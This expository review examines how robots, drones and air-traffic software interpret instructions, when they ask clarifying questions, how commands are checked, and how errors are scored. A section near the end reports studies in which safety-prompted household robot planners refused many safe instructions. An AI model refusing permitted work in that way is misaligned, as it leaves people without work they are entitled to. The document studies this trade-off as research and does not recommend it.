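Suppose a supervisor gives each of five drones an instruction every two minutes, and the drones respond to two-thirds of them with a question, as KnowNo did in its kitchen tests. That makes 100 questions an hour. At the speeds Kwon and colleagues measured, answering them would take about four and a half minutes if they were all yes-or-no questions and 15 minutes if they were all open ones. The supervisor also has to listen to each question and then pick up their other work where they left off.

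Asking several questions together reduces the number of interruptions, but it only suits questions that can wait. In a second online study by Kwon and colleagues, 20 people were free to do other work while a robot supposedly explored a room. Fourteen preferred to get three questions in a row after a long wait, and six preferred one question a minute. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the preference is uncertain.

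People also stop reading questions when they are asked too often. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests from AI assistants and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and computer files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

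These reports don't show how often people approve something harmful, and a drone supervisor has more reason to pay attention than someone tidying files. But the same habit could easily form on a site. If one confirmation in 200 is wrong, the supervisor says "yes" 199 times for every time the answer should be "no". Asking "Water tank or fuel tank?" makes it harder to approve out of habit, because "yes" doesn't answer the question. Asking less often also helps. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found a single check at the end of a long task too late, but one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

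Answering a clarifying question can make people less careful afterwards, even when they answer it carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a lock and arranging its installation. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

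People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They also accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). The effect was strongest when the mistake concerned something they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

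This may be partly reasonable, because the questions made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, and people also accepted more of the correct ones. But a supervisor who has just answered "the water tank" could feel understood and not notice that the drone has chosen the wrong side of the tank.

### When the machine mishears the answer

The reply travels through the same wind and rotor noise as the instruction, so the machine can mishear it too. This is a particular risk for a yes-or-no reply because one misheard word reverses its meaning. The chance of an error also grows with each reply, as it does with each word of a callsign.

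Kwon and colleagues simulated this by reversing some of the answers that their robot received:

| Searches that found the right object | No added errors | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 23.7% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Open questions about each candidate | 17.5% | 16.6% | 16.9% |

The yes-or-no method lost nearly all its advantage when a fifth of the answers were reversed. It discards candidates after every reply and can't bring back one it has wrongly removed, whereas a longer answer with one wrong detail may still contain others that are right. When a fifth of the replies were "I don't know" instead, the yes-or-no method still succeeded in 21.2% of searches. A machine that can't tell whether it heard "yes" or "no" should therefore treat the reply as no answer and ask again rather than guess.

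Designers can also offer options that sound different, such as "water" and "fuel" instead of tank numbers. Buttons avoid speech recognition and would suit a supervisor at a desk, but a surgeon using both hands needs another way to reply.

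## Can a command be checked before it is carried out?

Once the supervisor has answered "the water tank", the command has only one possible meaning left and the drone could set off. But the software may have recorded the answer wrongly, or the flight may be impossible or against the site's rules. Conventional software can catch some of these problems before the drone moves, if the command is in a form it can check.

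### A command in a fixed format

As in Ameri and colleagues' drone-swarm parser, the language model only fills in a record with fixed fields. Ordinary code then decides whether the record is acceptable and works out the flight. For the supervisor's instruction, the record might be:

```
action:      INSPECT
drone:       3
target:      WATER_TANK
distance_m:  3
height_m:    6
```

The checker compares each field with a list or a limit. Suppose the site has five drones, a register of named objects and a height limit of 30 metres. The checker would respond to errors in the record as follows:

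| Error in the record | Checker's response |
|---|---|
| Drone 9 | Rejects it, because there is no such drone |
| Target "TANK_BY_GATE" | Rejects it, because the register has no such object |
| Height of 600 metres | Rejects it as too high |
| Fuel tank at 3 metres | Rejects it under the ten-metre rule |
| Fuel tank at 12 metres | Accepts it |

The last row is the dangerous case because the checker would accept an inspection of the wrong tank. The supervisor wanted the water tank inspected, but inspecting the fuel tank from 12 metres breaks no rule.

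A checker that repairs commands can make a misunderstood instruction harder to catch. Suppose a drone picks the wrong tank and produces the command "fuel tank at 3 metres", which is closer than the rules allow. Rejecting the command would alert the supervisor to the mistake, but if the checker increases the distance to ten metres without telling the supervisor, the command is allowed and the drone flies to the fuel tank.

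### A robot arm with a clarification track

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) applied this design to a robot arm that pours drinks and moves fruit. The language model receives a list of the objects the camera system has found and can call a few tools, such as "pick" and "pour". A call to "pour" specifies a target, a tilt angle and a duration. The software checks that every field is present and of the right type, that the numbers are within limits, and that the target is on the list.

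Planning software then searches for a movement the arm can make without hitting anything in a 3D model of the scene. The language model never sets a path or a joint angle, so it can't cause an error like the rescaled coordinates in Sautenkov and colleagues' prototype.

Vague requests go to a separate clarification track. If someone says "pour the coffee into the cup" and there are two cups, the model can query the camera system or ask the person, but it has no access to the tools that move the arm. If the ambiguity remains, the task stops. Withholding those tools is safer than prompting the model not to guess, because the model may not follow the prompt. However, the system has to notice the ambiguity first. If it treats "the cup" as specific enough, either cup will pass all three checks.

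The researchers ran four pouring tasks ten times each:

| Successful trials out of 10 | Full system | Fixed script | Same model without a set order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pour, little clutter | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Several sources | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Several materials | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cluttered scene | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Overall, the full system succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 50% for the script and 47.5% for the model without a set order. These figures don't show how much the checks helped, because the version in the last column kept them. Hong and colleagues also didn't measure the clarification track separately.

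Retrying mattered most. Without it, the full system's success rate fell to 25%, because the planner often fails to find a workable grasp on the first attempt. Retrying is reasonable when only the movement changes, but a language model that responded to a rejected command by trying another target would be guessing at the target again.

In a separate test with fruit, the arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts. The one failure was a collision, caused by an error in the estimated position of an object near the edge of the camera's view. The arm moves only after the software has found a clear path, but the software checks the path against its model of the scene, which had the object in the wrong place.

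### Small moves for a drone

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* instead limits the harm a misunderstanding can do by treating speech, gestures and button presses as requests for one of a few small moves. "Go left" moves the drone at most one metre, and "go up" at most half a metre. To avoid confusion over viewpoint, "right" always means the operator's right, even though the drone faces the operator.

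The software first checks that its interpretation of the operator's request is likely enough to be correct. It then tests the planned path against the terrain, nearby drones and speed limits. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens the move until it is safe, or rejects it if no safe version exists. It keeps checking during the flight and makes the drone hover if something goes wrong.

A drone that mistakes "right" for "left" will therefore go only a metre the wrong way, even if the move is permitted. However, the supervisor can't simply ask for an inspection and has to steer the drone to the tank step by step. Small errors can also add up. The drone must stay within five metres of an anchor point, but the anchor moves with every command, so 20 "go forward" commands can take it 20 metres.

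When the developers put obstacles in the way of a simulated drone, their prototype stopped or shortened the move. The design is promising but still needs a proper test. The developers conclude that the system interprets voice and button commands reliably, but they give no accuracy figures, and the model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or radio delays.

### Rules about time

Some rules depend on what has already happened. A checker can't tell from a single record whether a drone may enter a closed zone if the rule is "never enter the zone until cleared". Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which combines statements that are true or false at each moment with symbols for time. If "zone" means that the drone is in the zone and "cleared" means that it has clearance, the rule is

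$$\neg\,\text{zone}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{cleared}$$

Here $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Two other common symbols are $\Box$ ("always") and $\Diamond$ ("at some point"). Software can check a planned flight against the rule moment by moment. It can also compute a way to control the drone that is certain to follow the rule, provided its model of the drone and site is accurate.

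Writing the rule in symbols brings out questions that the English sentence leaves open. The standard "until" requires clearance to come eventually, so a drone that stays out forever because nobody clears it has broken the rule. A weaker version, written $\mathcal{W}$, drops that requirement. Neither version covers what happens if someone withdraws the clearance:

| Formula | If clearance never comes | If someone withdraws clearance |
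|---|---|---|
| $\neg\,\text{zone}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{cleared}$ | The rule is broken even if the drone stays out | The drone may still enter |
| $\neg\,\text{zone}\;\mathcal{W}\;\text{cleared}$ | The drone must stay out | The drone may still enter |
| $\Box(\text{zone} \rightarrow \text{cleared})$ | The drone must stay out | The drone must be outside |

The arrow in the last formula means "only if", so the drone may be in the zone only while it has clearance. A supervisor would probably want this version, although "until cleared" sounds closer in meaning to the other formulas.

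Signal temporal logic adds measurements and time limits. For example, a rule that the drone must stay at least ten metres from the fuel tank for the next 600 seconds is

$$\Box_{[0,600]}\,(d_{\text{fuel}} \geq 10)$$

where $d_{\text{fuel}}$ is the distance to the tank in metres.

### How accurately can software write these rules?

Few supervisors can write such formulas, so researchers have language models translate ordinary instructions into them. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared two of the strongest current models with a small translator that runs on the robot itself. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula:

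| Correct translations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Onboard translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot errands | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with unfamiliar rule structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 mine-rover commands | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

For the errands and the rover commands, the onboard translator answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is. Ordinary code then puts the answers into a template, so the formula is always grammatically valid. Translating a rover command takes about 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

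The rover test is the closest to an industrial site because the rover has a fixed list of places and actions. The best model got about one command in 36 wrong. A language model had reworded the test commands, so real operators' commands may be harder to interpret. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) reports 94.8% accuracy for a fine-tuned model on drone navigation instructions.

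Schön and colleagues wanted a translator that works without asking the user for clarification. If an instruction has two readings, the translator picks the more probable one. It also calculates a probability for each reading, so designers could make it ask the user when two readings have similar probabilities.

Automatic checks miss many translation errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were grammatically valid 93.7% of the time on a harder test but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Software also checked that each formula could be satisfied and wasn't trivially true, and 86.2% of the outputs passed all the checks. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed every check but had the wrong meaning. The newest models would probably do much better on this test, but their remaining errors could pass the same checks.

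Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, looked at what goes wrong. They had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 software requirements five times each. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%. The most common errors, some of which occurred together, were:

- leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas)
- defining a basic statement badly, for instance by packing several conditions into one (29)
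- writing a formula that can stay true when the requirement is broken (23)
- leaving out a time symbol (18)

The models did worst, at 17%, on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A similar rule for a drone would be "You may enter the zone except during refuelling." A model might translate this as

$$\Box(\neg\,\text{refuelling} \rightarrow \text{entry allowed})$$

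This formula allows entry when nobody is refuelling, but it doesn't forbid entry during refuelling, so a checker would approve a flight into the zone at the worst possible time. The safety part of the rule needs a different formula:

$$\Box(\text{refuelling} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{zone})$$

Language models can also misread "unless". In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated an "unless" clause in an aerospace requirement as a simple "not", when the clause meant "until a condition occurs".

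Software can catch some mistranslated commands by calculating whether the resulting mission is achievable. In one test mission in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), such software rejected an unachievable translation before planning began. This kind of check can't catch a mistranslated mission that the drone is able to fly.

### A valid proof about the wrong tank

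Suppose the operator meant a different tank, but the language model has written "fuel tank at 12 metres". Software can prove that the planned flight reaches the fuel tank, never comes within ten metres of it and stays out of the closed zone until cleared. Even if the proof is correct, the drone will inspect the wrong tank, because the proof does not check which tank the operator meant.

The proof compares the plan with the formal command, and neither contains what the supervisor meant. Engineers call this comparison verification, as distinct from validation, which checks that the command matches what people want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, use this distinction to explain why formal methods need human judgement. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) similarly points out that when people misunderstand a rule they have written, the tool "will blindly apply" it.

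More powerful proof software doesn't remove this limit, so the system has to show the command to the supervisor in a form they can judge.

### Showing the operator what the machine understood

The simplest check is a paraphrase, like the back brief Freestone recommends. The system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) lists in plain English the objects it has identified and the order of the steps. The user confirms them or explains what is wrong, in which case the language model writes a new formula.

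Fixed rules translate the formula directly into English steps. This is safer than having a language model write the paraphrase, because the model might repeat the operator's original wording and hide its mistake.

The evidence suggests that people often miss errors this way, at least in complicated rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a robot in a capture-the-flag game and asked whether the rules guaranteed a win. People chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They preferred rules in English but did no better with them than with formulas. They tended to approve rules, and were usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when they were wrong.

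Hurley and colleagues then had some of their 55 participants draw example paths that the rules allowed before answering. This increased the time they took from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Accuracy rose only from 62% to 66% or 67%, where guessing would have scored 50%, and the increase could easily be chance.

Checking a drone's destination is much easier than checking a long rule. The participants in these studies had to think about every path the rule allowed, while a supervisor who hears "fuel tank" only has to notice one wrong word. The studies are a good reason not to make operators approve general rules in the middle of a job, but they don't show that short paraphrases fail.

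One participant found it useful to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. Software could similarly show the worst flight a rule allows, such as one that enters the zone after someone has withdrawn the clearance. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people such cases automatically, but didn't test this.

A simulated preview shows the plan as a video. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) built simulations automatically from a robot's own map and asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. The preview improved predictions by up to 18% for plans with an impossible step, such as opening a fridge with a hand that is already full. It made no significant difference for plans in which every step worked but the result might be wrong.

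That is a serious weakness, because flying to the wrong tank is an error of the second kind. The preview could also display an error message for impossible steps, so it helped most with problems the software had already found. However, the participants were judging plans for someone else's task, and a supervisor who knows which tank they meant might do better. Preparation time is another obstacle. A detailed simulation of about 30 objects took around an hour to build, so a site would have to prepare it in advance and keep it up to date.

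A map with the chosen tank marked may be a better check for this error, because the supervisor can compare the mark with the place where they saw the stain. None of these studies tested a map, and the supervisor has to look away from the work to read one. A map also doesn't stop people from approving out of habit.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to pick the right rule from several, instead of asking whether one rule is right. Similarly, a drone system could show both tanks on the map, without marking its own choice, and ask the supervisor to tap the intended one. Ordinary code could then compare the tap with the target in the command and stop the drone if they differ. This takes a few seconds, so a site might reserve it for flights near something dangerous.

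## How should misunderstandings be scored when some are far worse?

How much checking a site needs depends on how often its software misunderstands instructions and how much harm each misunderstanding could do. The usual measures cover only how often misunderstandings happen.

### What the usual measures count

Intent accuracy is the share of instructions for which the software picks the right kind of action. Slot F1 measures how well it fills in the details, such as the altitude. It combines precision ($P$), the share of the slots it filled that are right, with recall ($R$), the share of the instruction's slots that it got right:

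$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Exact match counts an instruction as correct only if the action and every slot are right.

Suppose a controller says, "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level two five zero, turn right heading two seven zero, contact Praha Radar on one two seven decimal one." The five slots are the callsign, altitude, heading, controller and frequency. One program's only mistake is to record flight level 350, which is 10,000 feet too high. Another's only mistake is to record "Praha Control" instead of "Praha Radar". Both have perfect intent accuracy, a slot F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of zero, although the first error could cause a collision and the second would hardly matter.

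### A score that one bad error can sink

A consequence-aware score counts errors according to the harm they could cause. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, built one for air traffic control and published it in August 2026. They asked 40 controllers (30 in China, five in Singapore and five in India) to rate from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information. The researchers then turned the average ratings into a few levels of weight:

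| Slot | Average rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after passing RIVER" | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

The simplest way to use the weights is to add up those of the correct slots and divide by the total, much as Chang and colleagues did in the Changi study. If $m_i$ is 1 when slot $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong or missing, this linear score is

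$$\text{linear} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here, several correct slots can make up for a wrong altitude. The newer score prevents this by multiplying instead of adding:

$$\text{geometric} = \prod_i (\epsilon + m_i)^{\,w_i/W}$$

$W$ is the total weight, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, which keeps the score just above zero. A correct slot contributes a factor of almost exactly 1, and a missed slot contributes $\epsilon$ raised to its share of the weight. If the missed slots together carry a share $f$ of the weight, the two scores are therefore

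$$\text{linear} = 1 - f \qquad\qquad \text{geometric} \approx \epsilon^{f} = 10^{-5f}$$

If the software misses one of two equally weighted slots, $f$ is 0.5. The linear score is 0.5 and the geometric score is $10^{-2.5}$, or about 0.003. If the software misses the action itself, the score is zero.

The penalty depends on a slot's share of the weight, so the same error carries a smaller penalty in a long instruction than in a short one. Missing the runway in a clearance that also has a callsign, a waypoint and a condition gives a score of 0.03. Missing the frequency in an instruction with only a callsign and a frequency gives 0.04, although the controllers rated a runway error more than twice as serious.

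The constant $\epsilon$ also affects how harsh the score is. The paper says that varying it over four orders of magnitude left the reported scores unchanged, which seems inconsistent with the formula. When the missed slot carries a sixth of the weight, the formula gives a score of 0.15 with the paper's constant but 0.32 with a constant of 0.001.

### Eight models and 500 instructions

The first test uses 500 transcribed utterances from American and European air traffic. Five controllers labelled the actions and slots in each. More than a third of the utterances contain several actions, and just over half contain a condition. The researchers gave eight models the text and definitions of the labels, but no examples:

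| Model | Slot F1 | Linear | Geometric | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
| Qwen-plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.255 | 19.6% |
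| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

These runs date from April 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models. GPT-5.4 did clearly better than GPT-5.1, so current models would probably score higher still.

Chang and colleagues treat the difference between slot F1 and the geometric score as a "semantic-safety gap", but a score that multiplies will nearly always be lower than one that adds, so any imperfect model would show some gap, even if its errors were harmless. The ranking of the models is more informative. GPT-5.1 scores higher than DeepSeek on F1 but lower on the geometric score, because it more often lost an essential part of the instruction.

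The last column, a form of exact match, ranks the models in nearly the same order as the geometric score. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku swap places, and they are almost tied. The simpler measure would have worked about as well for choosing between these models.

Missing or incorrect conditions were the most common problem. Across all eight models, 57% of the actions got a geometric score below 0.10, and half of those lacked a correct condition. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but an aircraft that climbs before RIVER may meet other traffic.

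### Do controllers agree with the score?

To check the score, five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs from 1 to 5 according to how well it preserved the meaning of the instruction. A correlation of 1 with these ratings would be perfect agreement:

| Measure | Correlation with controllers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Slot F1 | 0.44 |
| Slot F1 with risk weights | 0.53 |
| Linear score | 0.59 |
| Geometric score | 0.68 |

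This is the best evidence for the geometric score, but the score still accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings (0.68 squared is 0.46), compared with about a fifth for F1. The researchers didn't report the same figure for exact match, which is needed to judge whether the extra mathematics is worthwhile.

In another check, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. The geometric score matched their choice in 76% of pairs, compared with 41% for F1. The paper says that in each pair, the output with the higher F1 had lost something critical and the other had kept it. If that description is accurate, the controllers judged the output with the critical loss to be safer in 41% of pairs. Either they disagreed with the researchers about what is critical, or not every pair fit the description.

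The weights are also opinions, and the controllers' opinions varied. Half of them rated a readback that drops a condition as "high" risk, 37.5% as "critical" and 7.5% as "extreme". But the exact weights make little difference to the results. When the researchers gave every slot the same weight, GPT-5.4's score moved only from 0.541 to 0.530, and the ranking stayed the same. The controllers' ratings therefore contribute very little. The score is harsh mostly because it is calculated by multiplying, so almost any missing slot lowers it sharply.

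### Harmless differences that look like errors

A harsh score is useful only if it defines errors well. In this benchmark, a slot is correct only if the model marks exactly the same words as the controllers did. For "turn left heading two eight zero", the controllers marked "turn left" as the action and "heading two eight zero" as the value. A model that marks the whole phrase as the action gets no credit for the heading slot, even though the phrase includes the number.

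In 93 instructions with a numerical heading, the eight models kept the number in 74% to 94% of cases. Yet the four models used in the prompting tests had, on average, only 21% of headings marked exactly right. The geometric score uses the same matching rule, so many of its near-zero scores for headings probably reflect where a model divided the phrase. A badly divided phrase might cause an error in software that passes the heading to an autopilot, but it would not mislead a person reading the output.

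Chung found similar problems in other air traffic data. One reference label split "report passing one three thousand feet" after "passing", while the model split it after "report". Another label contained a runway "one four three", which cannot exist because runway numbers have at most two digits. A fairer test would compare the values themselves and score their format separately.

### Better prompts and risk-weighted training

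The matching rule also affects how to read the improvements. Averaged over four models, the geometric score was 0.319 with definitions alone, 0.421 with air traffic rules added, 0.638 with worked examples added instead, and 0.598 with both. The best single result was DeepSeek's 0.707 with both. The examples show a model what matters in an instruction, but also where the controllers divide a phrase. The second effect probably explains much of the rise in headings marked exactly right, from 21% to 74% with examples.

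The researchers also trained small models on about 2,000 further instructions. Ordinary training penalises an error on every token (a word or part of one) equally. Risk-weighted training multiplies the penalty for each token by a weight $\alpha_i$, which is highest for altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \times \text{error}_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Qwen3-8B's geometric score rose from 0.109 to 0.515 with ordinary training and to 0.686 with risk-weighted training. The model got everything right on 39.6% of instructions with ordinary training and 58.4% with risk-weighted training. A model small enough to run on a site's own computer can therefore beat GPT-5.4 without examples. However, the risk-weighted version went through the training data three times and the ordinary version only twice, so some of its advantage may come from the extra pass. Its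 slot F1 was also higher, as one would expect from longer training.

### Rating a dangerous readback as mild

The second test concerns software that listens to a pilot's readback and warns the controller about errors. Chang and colleagues constructed 1,000 readbacks, 100 in each of ten categories:

| Severity | Categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | Exact readback; harmless filler such as "uh"; same number in another format |
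| High | Wrong speed or frequency; speed or frequency left out; condition left out |
| Critical | Wrong altitude, heading or runway; one of these left out; wrong callsign |
| Extreme | Two or more critical errors |

A model had to say whether the readback was correct, what kind of error it contained and how severe the error was. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of all readbacks whose severity the model got right, and the second is the share it rated as milder than they were:

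| Model | Definitions only | With rules and examples | After risk-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6% / 10.0% | 87.8% / 5.7% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% / 45.9% | 54.0% / 4.9% | – |
| Qwen-plus | 53.0% / 4.9% | 64.0% / 2.3% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% / 15.7% | 52.6% / 8.9% | 90.6% / 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% / 24.0% | – | 93.0% / 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% / 3.1% | – | 93.6% / 8.0% |

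The second figures look better than they should because they include the 300 correct readbacks, which no model can rate too mildly. GPT-4o-mini underrated the danger of 459 of the 700 faulty readbacks, about two-thirds. Qwen-plus had almost the same geometric score as GPT-4o-mini in the first test but underrated only 7% of the faulty readbacks, so a model can extract slots well and still judge danger poorly.

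Before training, Llama had the lowest rate of underrating severity in its column, but it got the severity right in fewer than a quarter of cases. It rated most readbacks as more serious than they were. Training made it far more accurate but raised its rate of underrating from 3.1% to 8.0%. A developer who looked only at that rate would have kept the untrained version, which would give a controller a large number of exaggerated warnings.

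Accuracy in judging whether a readback was correct is also misleading. Given only definitions, the models were right 71% to 79% of the time, but a program that rejected every readback would have scored 70%, because 70% of them were faulty.

### When real errors are rare

Errors are much less common on real radio frequencies, which changes how useful an alarm is. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues tested one monitor on both kinds of material in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. The monitor recognised the speech, then compared the controller's commands with those in the pilot's readback.

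| | Acted-out exchanges | Real Icelandic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with an error | 51 of 76 | 87 of 2,200 |
| Errors caught | 42 (82%) | 71 (82%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 145 |
| Share of alarms that were false | 13% | 67% |

The monitor raised false alarms in about 7% of the error-free exchanges in real traffic, compared with 24% of the acted-out ones. But correct exchanges were so much more common in real traffic that false alarms outnumbered true ones two to one. Helmke and colleagues warn that controllers will probably start to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

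Overall accuracy hides this problem. If 2% of exchanges contain an error, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SCOPE* that a language model was 91% accurate at sorting messages into correct readbacks, several kinds of faulty readback, and messages that aren't readbacks. They made the faulty readbacks by altering real, correct ones, because genuine errors were too scarce. If such a monitor misjudged 9% of correct readbacks and 9% of faulty ones, then in 1,000 real exchanges it would catch 18 of the 20 errors and raise 88 false alarms.

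Constructed errors may also not match the kinds that occur in practice. Half of the errors in the Icelandic recordings were missing readbacks, and only 12% were incorrect readbacks. The benchmark by Chang and colleagues includes readbacks with missing items but has no category for a pilot who doesn't reply. They accept that it can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic. It is better suited to finding which errors a model overlooks. Dropped conditions are again among the hardest to identify.

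A monitor could still be valuable. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites research in which en route controllers caught up to 90% of readback errors, but Helmke and colleagues cite figures of 63% in towers and 50% on approach. Not every error needs an alarm, since a pilot who reads back a wrong frequency will often correct the mistake without help. A report on the Icelandic project published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, recommends finding out which alerts help controllers before trying to reduce the false ones.

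### Harm on one side, needless caution on the other

The same problem arises when a machine decides whether to act, ask or refuse. Suppose a supervisor gives a drone 1,000 instructions, of which 900 are clear, 80 ambiguous and 20 unsafe. The "selective" drone below wrongly acts on one in ten of the instructions it shouldn't carry out as given, asks needlessly about one clear instruction in 20, and otherwise decides correctly:

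| Drone | Correct decisions | Acted when it shouldn't have | Needless questions or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 90.0% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Always asks | 8.0% | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
| Always refuses | 2.0% | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
| Selective | 94.5% | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 |

The selective drone makes 90% fewer wrongful actions than the one that always acts, yet its overall accuracy is only 4.5 points higher. A useless drone could score perfectly on either one of the last two columns, so a developer has to report both. The developer also needs to count needless questions and needless refusals separately, because a refusal can stop the job.

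Tests of household robots show how large the trade-off can be. In *MADRA* (2025), planners based on GPT-4 refused fewer than 10% of unsafe instructions. A safety prompt made them refuse more of these, but they also refused up to 40% of safe instructions and completed only 32% of the safe tasks. A system in which several copies of the model debated the risk refused 92% of the unsafe instructions and completed 73% of the safe ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar result in another household test, where prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task.

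These are older models. The newer ones Derner tested almost never carried out an unsafe instruction, so a benchmark that contains only unsafe instructions would give models like them nearly the same score. *GuardianBench* (2026) avoids this by pairing the same picture with a safe and an unsafe instruction, so a model that refuses whenever it sees something dangerous will fail on the safe one.

Some newer tests also record what the machine did instead of acting. *LEASH* (2026) sorts each robot run into harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. The last group can include both sensible questions and pointless refusals. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses: carrying out the instruction, carrying it out within limits, asking, refusing, recovering alone, and calling for a person.

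Air traffic researchers make a similar distinction between wrong and missing commands. In *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain*, Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2021) treat each complete command as a unit and divide three counts by the number of commands in the reference: commands the software got right, commands it got wrong or invented, and commands it missed. In their example with four reference commands, the rates are 50%, 50% and 25%, which add up to more than 100% because the software invented one of the commands. The controller has to type in a missed command, but might not notice a wrong one, such as a right turn instead of a left.

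A single average over all errors, like the one Derner calculates with his loss matrix, is useful for choosing an action but can hide very different behaviour. With his values, an average loss of 0.20 over 100 instructions could mean 20 needless questions, five refusals of clear instructions, four actions on ambiguous ones, or a single unsafe action. Developers should publish the count of each error along with the average, so sites that weigh the errors differently can recalculate it.

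## What evidence should come before use?

A published count of zero dangerous errors means little if the test was small. A drone that misreads one instruction in fifty has about a two-in-three chance of getting through twenty without a mistake.

### What a clean test proves

If software misreads each instruction with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, its chance of making no mistake in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

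$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 142 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 142 trials are CATWAY's unsafe instructions, and Derner calculates the 2.1% bound separately for each of the six model set-ups. All six were tested on the same instructions, so an instruction that causes one to fail could cause the others to fail too. Treating all 852 decisions as independent trials would have lowered the bound to 0.35% and made the set-ups look much safer.

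Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. Developers can't avoid the extra trials by fixing the fault and repeating the same test, because they would then have fitted the software to the test.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds strict, but small rates add up. At the earlier pace of 150 instructions an hour, a supervisor of five drones gives 1,200 in an eight-hour shift. The chance of at least one misreading in a shift is then

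$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1200} \approx 11\%$$

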